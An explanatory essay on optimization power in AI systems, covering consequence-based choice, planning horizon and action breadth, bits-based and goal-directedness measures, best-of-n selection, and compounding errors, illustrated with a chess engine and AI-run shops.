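# Optimization power in AI systems: how long horizons and broad action spaces combine

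## Choosing actions by their consequences

Optimization power is how strongly a system brings about outcomes that would be very unlikely without it. Researchers can measure it in bits. It matters for AI safety because a powerful optimizer gets results, which may not be ones anybody wanted. Much of this power comes from choosing actions for their likely consequences. How much a system can achieve this way depends on how far ahead it looks and how many parts of the world its actions can change.

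The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) and an assistant that ran a small shop both choose actions by their consequences, at least some of the time. Before it moves, Leela explores possible continuations of the game, estimates how they would end, and plays the move with the best estimated outcome. The assistant ran its shop (a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment) in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic for about a month in the spring of 2025. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the trial, describes the assistant as a version of the language model Claude with the task "to generate profits". The assistant could research products on the web, order stock, pay people to help with the lifting, talk to customers on the office chat system and change prices.

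Leela is much better at its job than the assistant, whose shop lost money. But the assistant changed more of the world. People carried goods into an office on its orders, and staff took a tungsten cube and a bag of chips that it had given away, while Leela's moves affect only the board. So skill at choosing actions can't explain why the assistant had the larger effect.

### What the choice consists of

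Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a test for telling agents from other things, and their paper *Discovering Agents* gives a good minimal example of choosing actions by their consequences. A mouse on ice stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can head left or right. It ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

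An outcome is a way things can turn out, here cheese or no cheese. A preference ordering ranks the outcomes from worse to better. An action is an option open to the system at a given step, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left, so a mouse that wants cheese heads right. This is an example of consequence-based choice, also known as consequentialist reasoning, in which a system picks an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a preferred outcome.

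If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change heads left. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that when outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is sometimes not enough to choose an action. Knowing that a win beats a draw and a draw beats a loss doesn't settle whether to accept a sure draw or gamble on a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. That choice requires numerical values for the outcomes. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the gamble is worth 0.6 on average, which is more than the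 sure draw. In general, for each action, the system multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given that action and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

When we predict what a goal-seeking system will do, we assume that it chooses actions by their consequences, and the prediction can fail. A customer offered an AI shop assistant $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The assistant replied that it would keep the request in mind. Following Arbital's analysis, predicting that a profit-seeking assistant would take the deal assumes that it can forecast what happens if it orders the drink and if it doesn't, that the forecasts differ by about $85, that it ranks outcomes by money, and that the ranking decides what it does next. At least one of these assumptions failed, and it's hard to tell from outside which.

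### Search, learning and selection

A system can come to act as if it foresaw results by searching through predicted futures, by repeating what worked, or by being selected as the best of many candidates.

Explicit search is the easiest to recognise. For any position, Leela's neural network gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at what to explore, and forecasts the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then follows lines of play in simulation. Moves with a high first guess or good forecasts get more visits, and the engine plays the most visited move, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally for whatever scores high on an explicit objective.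 By that standard, the person who searched for a good bottle cap design is an optimizer, but the bottle cap is not. Optimization power is a looser notion because it concerns the results a system achieves, whatever its inner workings.

A learned policy can do without the search. In one common method for learning the video game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, a neural network receives the screen as input and outputs a probability of moving the paddle up. After each batch of games, the training procedure makes the moves from won games a little more likely and the moves from lost games a little less likely. After many thousands of games the network plays well, but it may contain no forecast of what happens if the paddle moves. Arbital calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist". The network still makes its moves because they win, but only indirectly, since training favored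 moves that won in the past and Pong stays the same.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested trained programs on altered versions of Pong and other Atari games. The computer opponent in Pong follows the ball, so its paddle shows the ball's height, and trained programs use that paddle to position their own. In one altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should make the game no harder for a person, but programs that rely on the opponent's paddle play worse. Across 17 games and some thirty altered versions, most of them simplifications, every type of program lost a significant part of its score, although one still averaged above expert human level. The 128 people in a companion study adapted far better.

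A system with an explicit forecast has an advantage when its environment changes, because the forecast is quicker to update. In *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict the next frames of Atari games and another to estimate the value of each action. After a switch to a different game mode, the predictor needed thousands of samples to adapt, while the value network needed millions. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. By this test, a frozen Pong policy is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is, because retraining in a changed game would yield a different policy.

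Selecting by consequences does not require foresight in producing any single candidate. A programmer who has a model write a hundred solutions and keeps one that passes the tests is doing this, and natural selection does it on a much larger scale. It is roughly accurate to say that spiders weave webs to catch prey, even though evolution involves no foresight. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* says that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only through consequences that actually occurred. For example, human desires were good at producing children in the ancestral environment, but natural selection could not have shaped them in anticipation of the birth control pill.

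These routes also nest inside one another. Training a network is itself a search through possible settings of the network, so an optimizer produced even the Pong player, which need not be an optimizer itself. A selection process can also produce things that search. Evolution produced plants, which run on fixed responses, but also people, who plan. This is one reason Arbital gives for thinking that consequence-based choice will be hard to remove from useful AI systems.

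The neural network in the chess engine Leela has learned to look ahead. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the engine's external search and studied the network alone, which proposes a move straight from the position. On hard puzzles that the network solved, a simple probe of its internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The researchers then set to zero a single number that carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this weakened the network's preference for the right move by at least the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of board states up to seven moves ahead, depending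 on the starting position.

So training had put look-ahead into the policy, but it doesn't always determine the final move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network has the winning move, usually a sacrifice, but the final output replaces it, most often with a quiet move. They recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions by steering the network away from its later layers' bias toward safe moves.

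The shop assistant may have had a similar problem, caused by agreeableness rather than caution. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it far too willing to grant discounts. After an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the employee discount, the assistant announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools improved the business in the trial's second phase. One of the most effective changes was requiring the assistant to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. This made it forecast the results of an offer before acting, which is roughly what a consequentialist agent does.

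### From the chessboard to the supermarket

A system can forecast accurately within one domain without predicting effects outside it. Leela's forecasts end with the result of the chess game, so they don't distinguish one win from another or cover ways of winning outside the game, such as influencing the arbiter. A person can choose a move for its more distant effects. In Arbital's example, a move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money, which pays for a rental car, which the player drives to the supermarket for milk. Arbital calls following such chains from one domain into the next cross-domain consequentialism, and treats the ability as a critical part of human intelligence.

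This mostly explains the puzzle about the shop. Profit depends on chains of events involving suppliers, helpers and customers, so actions involving any of them can increase it, and the assistant had the tools to take some of those actions. In a later project, Andon Labs, the AI safety startup that helped run the office shop, signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco store. It gave an AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a muralist, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna also hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their formal employer (Fortune, 2026).

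It is easier for an AI agent to act in a new domain than to predict what its actions will lead to. In the second phase of the office shop, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price set in advance. The assistant and a second AI agent, installed as its chief executive, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The agents could easily make such a deal by sending messages, but they had not foreseen that it would be illegal.

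### Horizon and breadth

People use the word "horizon" for several quantities. In the strict sense, a system's horizon is how far into the future it weighs outcomes when choosing an action. Designers often set it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an outcome's weight once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

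Planning depth is how many steps ahead a system works out before it acts, and it can be far shorter than the horizon. A Pong policy may have a planning depth of zero even though its training rewarded moves for points that came many frames later. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues built an Atari planner that looked at most five steps ahead and used a learned estimate for everything beyond that. Although its predictions were nearly perfect, it beat the same method without planning on only one of five games.

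Task length, another distinct measure, is the time a skilled person would need for a piece of work that an AI system completes. It describes the work, so a system that looks only a short way ahead can still be given a long task, as the example of the month-long shop, where discount codes returned, suggests.

A system's action space is the set of actions open to it at each step. The breadth of that space is how many different parts of the world those actions can change, which is different from the number of actions. The first stone in a game of Go can go on any of 361 points, all on one board, while a switch that cuts the power to a city has only two positions but affects much of what happens there. Sending a message is a single kind of action with more possible contents than anyone could list, and its breadth depends mostly on who reads the message and what they are able to do.

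With these distinctions in hand, four familiar kinds of AI system fall into a rough grid.

| | Narrow breadth | Wide breadth |
|---|---|---|
| **Short horizon** | Automated trading: buy, sell and cancel orders, often within seconds or hours | Code generation: one program per request, which could do nearly anything a computer can |
| **Long horizon** | Game-playing programs: every move serves the final result, on one board | General assistants with tools: weeks of work through messages, payments and other people |

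Some of these placements are uncertain. A trading program has few kinds of action, but they move other people's money. Code generation belongs in the top row only if the system writes one piece of code at a time. An agent that works through a large project belongs one row down.

Agents in the bottom right-hand cell have also achieved less in business so far than their position suggests. By August 2026 Luna's store had made sales but no profit. Stan reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs had to tell it to look up its own rules. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents run a network of vending machines, four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based inventory program. Wide reach evidently doesn't guarantee strong steering, so comparing the four cells requires a way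 to measure steering separately.

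## Measuring how strongly a system steers outcomes

A chess rating and a shop's profit have no common unit, so comparing them can't show whether Leela steers its games more strongly than the assistant steered its shop. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a unit that could apply to both. His method ranks the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences and counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved, including that one. The system's optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that count divided by the total number of outcomes.

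Suppose a system gets the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the system's optimization power is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best outcome would give 3 bits and the worst would give 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and a one-in-a-million result is worth about 19.9 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from unrelated achievements add. A system that gets the best result on two unrelated eight-outcome puzzles has achieved the best of 64 combinations, which is worth 6 bits, 3 from each puzzle.

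A system can score high while producing outcomes people don't want, because the score is based on the system's own ranking. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would most like both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn. Suppose the AI ranks the three safe outcomes as people do but mistakenly ranks the crash highest. If it then causes the crash, it has achieved 2 bits of optimization by its own ranking and zero by ours.

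Cross and colleagues represent the strength of an optimizer as a number, k. At k = 0, the probabilities of the outcomes stay as they were. Raising k never lowers the average value of the outcome to the AI, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to the outcomes the AI values most. In one version, each outcome's original probability is multiplied by e^(k × value), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At the junction, the AI values the crash at 1 and the safe outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the probability of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to 31% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10. This mistaken ranking does little harm when the optimizer is weak but a lot when it is strong. The average value to people, who value the crash at 0, falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1 and 0.26 at k = 10.

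### Compared with what?

Counting outcomes assumes that they would all be equally likely without the system, which is rarely true. For example, a walker might take ten steps along a line, each to the left or right, trying to end as far right as possible. The walk can end in 11 places. If all 11 count equally, reaching the far right scores log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. But a walker who chose each direction by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting there, because all ten steps would have to go right. Against that baseline, reaching the far right scores 10 bits. If a strong wind would make even an aimless walker step right 90% of the time, the chance of getting there is 35%, so doing so scores only 1.5 bits.

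Yudkowsky's essay allows for this by letting outcomes have unequal weights. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several proposals, recommends using baseline probabilities throughout:

optimization power = −log₂(probability, without the system, of an outcome at least as good)

Weighting outcomes by their baseline probability answers an objection about how to list them. Impossible outcomes have a probability of zero, so they add nothing to the score. Splitting one outcome into two doesn't change the score either, as long as the two probabilities add up to the old one. Counting every outcome equally would make the score depend on the list. One commenter on the post imagined a list containing "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a huge number of ways of breaking them. Under equal counting, anything that preferred the first outcome would look like a superb optimizer.

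This measure needs a baseline, which is how likely the outcome would have been without the system. If a robot tidies a room that would otherwise have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy, the measure gives 11 bits. Some commenters objected that this number describes an observer's expectations and not the robot, because someone who knew everything about the room and the robot would have expected the room to be tidy and so would have measured no optimization. The reply was that the baseline concerns the room without the robot, however much the observer knows about the robot. In principle, it could come from an experiment that starts with the same messy room twice and leaves the robot out once.

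In simple cases this reply seems right. For Leela, a natural baseline is a player who picks legal moves at random. The baseline for an AI shop manager is less clear. It could be a shop that orders stock at random, a shop with a human manager, or no shop at all. In the vending-machine benchmark, four of the five AI agents did worse than a rule-based program, but they might look capable compared with random ordering. Another commenter on the post pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem.

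Even with an agreed baseline, a single high score can be luck. A system that picks blindly among eight equally likely outcomes gets the best one, worth 3 bits, an eighth of the time, and its average score is about 1.1 bits. A system's score is evidence of steering only if it beats that average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average score over all the outcomes it might lead to. In practice, this means running the system many times. A puzzle solver that gets the second-best result twice and the best result once scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or 2.33 per puzzle, but three puzzles are too few to tell how often it would get the best result.

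### Rare and valuable outcomes

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an online discussion of Yudkowsky's measure, opens with the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. The opening post argues that such an AI is nothing to fear. One reply attributed the small improvement to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimisation is enough to find one of them, and another hundred bits can't add much value.

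Bits measure how rarely the baseline produces an outcome at least as good, not how much the outcome is worth, so one action can score more bits than another and still have a lower average value. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have values of 0, 9 and 10. An action that guarantees the 9 scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the 0 or the 10 with equal probability scores 0.79 bits on average, although its average value is only 5.

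*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that takes into account the values a system assigns to outcomes. This is difficult because these values have no natural unit or zero point. If we multiply them all by ten or add five to each, the system will still make the same choices, so its optimization power shouldn't change.

The post first tries replacing the share of baseline probability with a share of baseline value, counted from the worst outcome up. If eight equally likely outcomes have values from 0 to 7, the values add up to 28. The best outcome accounts for 7 of that, or a quarter, so achieving it is worth 2 bits instead of 3. Changing the unit or the zero point makes no difference to this. Unfortunately, the score depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can never happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a value of −1,000 raises the score for the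 best outcome from 2 bits to almost 3. (According to the post, such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but by its own definition the score moves toward the one from the plain measure.)

The post also considers an approach by John Wentworth that gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its value. A system that maximizes average value then also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for those probabilities. But the number of bits one action saves over another equals the difference in their average values, so the measure again depends on the unit. If we counted the shop's profit in cents instead of dollars, the assistant would have a hundred times as much optimization power.

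Commenters suggested replacing bits with another measure. One alternative is to count how many standard deviations the result lies above the baseline average. Another is to measure how much of the gap between the baseline average and the best possible result the system closed. Both need numerical values for the outcomes, which we often don't have. Measuring in bits needs only a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which may be why people still do it despite its flaws.

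### Power and effort

An early comment on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A later one imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The money gives him far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied to the early comment that he didn't equate intelligence with bits of optimization in any one domain. His essay defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also depends on how efficiently a system gets results and in how many domains.

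It seems right to include money when judging what an AI system might do to the world. Luna's $100,000 and corporate card were part of its means of steering outcomes. The comments also included the opposite case, a vastly intelligent AI on a computer with no connection to the outside world, which has zero optimization power over that world.

A system with a low score can still have a large effect. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for signs that the coin might have survived. The measure depends only on how small a target the system hit, not on side effects. Since the chance of avoiding heads was already about one half, the AI scores roughly 1 bit.

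Measuring optimization in bits also ignores effort. For example, one task might call for ten million identical binary digits, and another for ten million binary digits that form an audio file of a pleasant song. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible sequences solve the first task, so solving it counts as 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences encode pleasant songs, so the second task counts as fewer bits, although it is much harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky's answer was that the first task looks easy because we immediately think of a short program that solves it. It would be the harder task for a system that could only guess and check.

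Critics also complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. A program that tries every possibility will eventually find the best one and get the highest score. *How to measure optimisation power* replies that a score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. A machine that needs ten years for an exhaustive search achieves nothing if somebody smashes it after one.

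That makes the measure consistent, but it doesn't distinguish a brilliant method from a huge computer. To do that, we need to measure effort separately, for example in trials, time or energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes dividing an agent's empowerment, the largest amount of information its actions can carry into the future state of its surroundings, by the energy used.

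The walker on the line shows how power differs from effort. One way to reach the far right is to take complete random walks until one ends there, which takes an average of 1,024 walks, or 10,240 steps. A walker who compares the two directions before each step needs only 10 comparisons. Both methods achieve 10 bits measured against random moves, but forecasting takes much less effort.

### How many bits selection gives

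When a system generates complete candidates and keeps the best, its optimization power is related to its effort in a simple way. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studies this for language models. The model writes n independent answers to a prompt, a scoring function ranks them, and the user sees only the top one.

Percentiles can show how much picking the best of n answers achieves. An answer's percentile is the share of the model's possible answers that it beats, weighted by how often the model gives them. If ties are negligible, a random answer's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a percentile below t only if all n do, which happens with probability tⁿ.

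If a model writes n answers, the best is selected, and the model then writes one more, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The new answer therefore beats the selected one with a probability of 1/(n + 1). Measured against the model's single answers, selection gives about log₂(n + 1) bits of optimization, which is close to log₂ n. For n = 1,000, this is about 10 bits. Each doubling of the number of answers adds only one bit, so 20 bits takes about a million answers and 30 bits about a billion.

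Researchers often use a different number, which measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of the model's answers. Its name is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the factor by which selection changes its probability, and then average the logarithm of this factor over the answers that selection produces. The derivation is short:

- Before selection, every percentile is equally likely. After selection, the probability of being below t is tⁿ, so the probability density at t is n·tⁿ⁻¹. This is the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer at percentile t.
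- The natural logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln t.
- For the best of n answers, the average of ln t is −1/n.
- The average shift is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000, the shift is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. This is lower than 10 bits because selection makes only the very best answers 1,000 times as likely, and the selected answer is usually a little below the top, where the factor is smaller.

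Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true shift can be far smaller. Their simplest example is equivalent to tossing a fair coin where heads is the better result. The best of 1,000 tosses is almost certainly heads. Going from a 50% chance of heads to near certainty is a shift of about 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5. More tosses can't raise the shift above 1 bit, because no result is better than heads.

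The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n attempts, which is plausible for long texts but not for yes-or-no questions. Selection can only choose outputs that the generator sometimes produces, which matters when a model writes many versions of a program and a test picks one.

### Pursuing a goal and being good at it

So far we have assumed that we know a system's goal. With an unfamiliar system, we may first want to know whether it is pursuing a given goal at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Under MEG, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it has this goal helps to predict what it does.

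Their main example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. This mouse can see where the cheese is and never slips, unlike the mouse on ice. It heads toward the cheese 80% of the time.

1. Choose the decision and the goal to test. Here the decision is which way to go, and the goal is to get the cheese, which has a value of 1 for success and −1 for failure.
2. For every achievable success rate, find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy favors the goal just enough to reach that rate and is otherwise unpredictable, so it adds no further assumptions about the mouse. In this example, these policies head toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β expresses how strongly the goal affects the choice. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it heads for the cheese almost every time.
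3. Pick the policy that best predicts the real mouse. This is the one with an 80% success rate, which has β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
4. Score its predictions by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the score of a purely random prediction, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG.

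A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of zero.

Changing the unit or the zero point of the values doesn't affect MEG, a property that *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sought in a measure. If a system can't affect the goal, its MEG is zero. The largest possible score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. Ten choices between left and right allow up to 10 bits, the same as the walker achieved against random moves. So a system that makes more decisions has more chances to show that it's pursuing a goal.

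Unlike optimization power, MEG does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance would separate the two cases.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without walking off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As more of the agent's moves became random, its MEG fell toward zero. MEG also fell when the goal area grew from one square to several, even though the agent still played optimally. Success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system is trying to succeed, because many other policies would also do well.

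Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, MEG is zero whatever the mouse does, so a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. It's also unclear how specific the description of a goal should be. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin.

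MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this. They note that the result depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses, and that any system with completely predictable behavior is maximally directed at performing its own actions. In their view, a score is evidence about a system, and a low score may only mean that nobody tested the right goal. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to discover a hidden goal, but less so for comparing two systems on a goal we have already chosen, such as profit.

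Another problem is that MEG mixes motivation with ability. Imagine a mouse that always wants the cheese but has a poor sense of where it is and goes the right way 80% of the time. Its score is 0.19, the same as that of a mouse that knows exactly where the cheese is but wants it only some of the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a system uses the abilities it has. (Everitt is also an author of the MEG paper.) They define goal-directedness as

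(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tests, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it helps to measure every block several times. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that makes errors of this size but always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If the towers averaged 15 cm for random pairs, 17 cm for the simulated builder and 16 cm for the model, the model would score 0.5.

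Most of the eight models tested, which were current in early 2025 or older, did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements, although most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Newer models may well do better, but the method doesn't depend on which models are tested.

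A similar test could help explain why the shop assistant passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. We could describe the offer to it outside the shop and ask how much profit the sale would make. If it got the answer right, it had the ability to see that the deal was good but didn't use it. If it got the answer wrong, pursuing profit more strongly wouldn't have helped.

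## Horizon: what looking further ahead adds, and where it stops

A shop assistant that made full use of its abilities would have sold the Irn-Bru, because the profit would have arrived within days. Buying a second fridge would be a harder decision, because it costs money now and may increase sales for years. Whether it's worth buying depends on how much weight the assistant gives to later profit.

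The discount factor γ sets this weight, which is γᵗ for a reward t steps ahead. The weights of all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This total serves as a rough horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, steps after the first hundred carry 37% of the total weight.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a system must make a permanent choice between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 per step from now on. Option B gives no reward for 10 steps, then 2 per step.

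- A is worth 1/(1 − γ).
- B is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), because its payments are twice as large but start 10 steps later.
- B is therefore better if 2γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which means that γ is above 0.933. This is a rough horizon of about 15 steps.

At γ = 0.9, A is worth 10 and B about 7. At γ = 0.99, A is worth 100 and B about 181. In general, if waiting d steps multiplies the payments by m, waiting becomes the better choice when the horizon exceeds about d/ln m steps. Doubling the delay doubles the required horizon. Small gains require a very long horizon, so waiting 10 steps for payments that are only 10% larger requires one of about 105 steps.

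So investment, preparation and sacrifice are worthwhile only for a system that looks far enough ahead. A system with too short a horizon would not buy the fridge, even if it could forecast the extra sales perfectly.

A longer horizon can also add optimization power. For example, B might require ten investments, one per step, each of which means giving up a payment of 1, and missing any one of them would ruin the plan. Completing all ten would be 10 bits of optimization relative to random choices, like the walker's ten steps to the right, if the system ranks this outcome highest. A system with γ = 0.9 would take the payment at the first step and never complete the plan, however good its forecasts.

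### How far ahead is far enough?

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could do the full calculation, but AIXI is a useful model of an agent that chooses actions by their consequences and has unlimited computation. Hutter derives most of the design from general principles and calls the choice of horizon its "only significant arbitrariness".

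The obvious ways of setting an agent's horizon don't solve the problem of choosing one. The horizon could be the agent's lifetime, but people often decide how long to run a system after seeing how well it does. A discount factor γ replaces the lifetime with another arbitrary number, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The horizon could also grow in proportion to the agent's age, but somebody still has to choose the proportion. Hutter thinks people roughly follow this pattern, since at age k they rarely plan more than k years ahead.

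An infinite horizon can lead an agent to put off reward forever. In Hutter's example, an agent that works for k days in a row can then take k² days off, and only days off bring reward. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would make only about two thirds of its life a holiday. A longer life makes it worth working longer first, because each extra day of work adds more than one day of holiday. With an infinite horizon, it is always better to work another day before resting, so the agent never rests and gets no reward.

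Hutter wasn't sure whether the choice of horizon matters much in practice, as long as the horizon is finite and very long. It does seem to matter for real systems, because they make mistakes, learn from limited data and face events that nobody can forecast.

### Small errors add up

A discount factor can also represent the probability of surviving each step, as Hutter notes. If a system has a 1% chance per step of permanently ruining its project, it should discount later rewards as if γ were 0.99, even if a reward next year counts as much toward its goal as a reward today.

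The same arithmetic limits the length of the tasks a system can complete. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any error makes the whole task fail, it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest task it can complete with probability s is therefore about ln s / ln p steps.

| Reliability per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
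|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while progress per step slows. The evaluation group METR had already found exponential growth in task length for software tasks.

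The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. If it had been 99% reliable at every turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

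The models became less reliable as they went on, which could have been due to the growing length of the conversation or to their own earlier mistakes in it. The researchers separated the two by replacing a chosen share of the earlier answers with wrong ones and measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them worse. This may be because language models learn to continue a text as it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

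Reasoning before answering solved this problem in the models tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models handle more words in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a reliability of about 99.99% per step.

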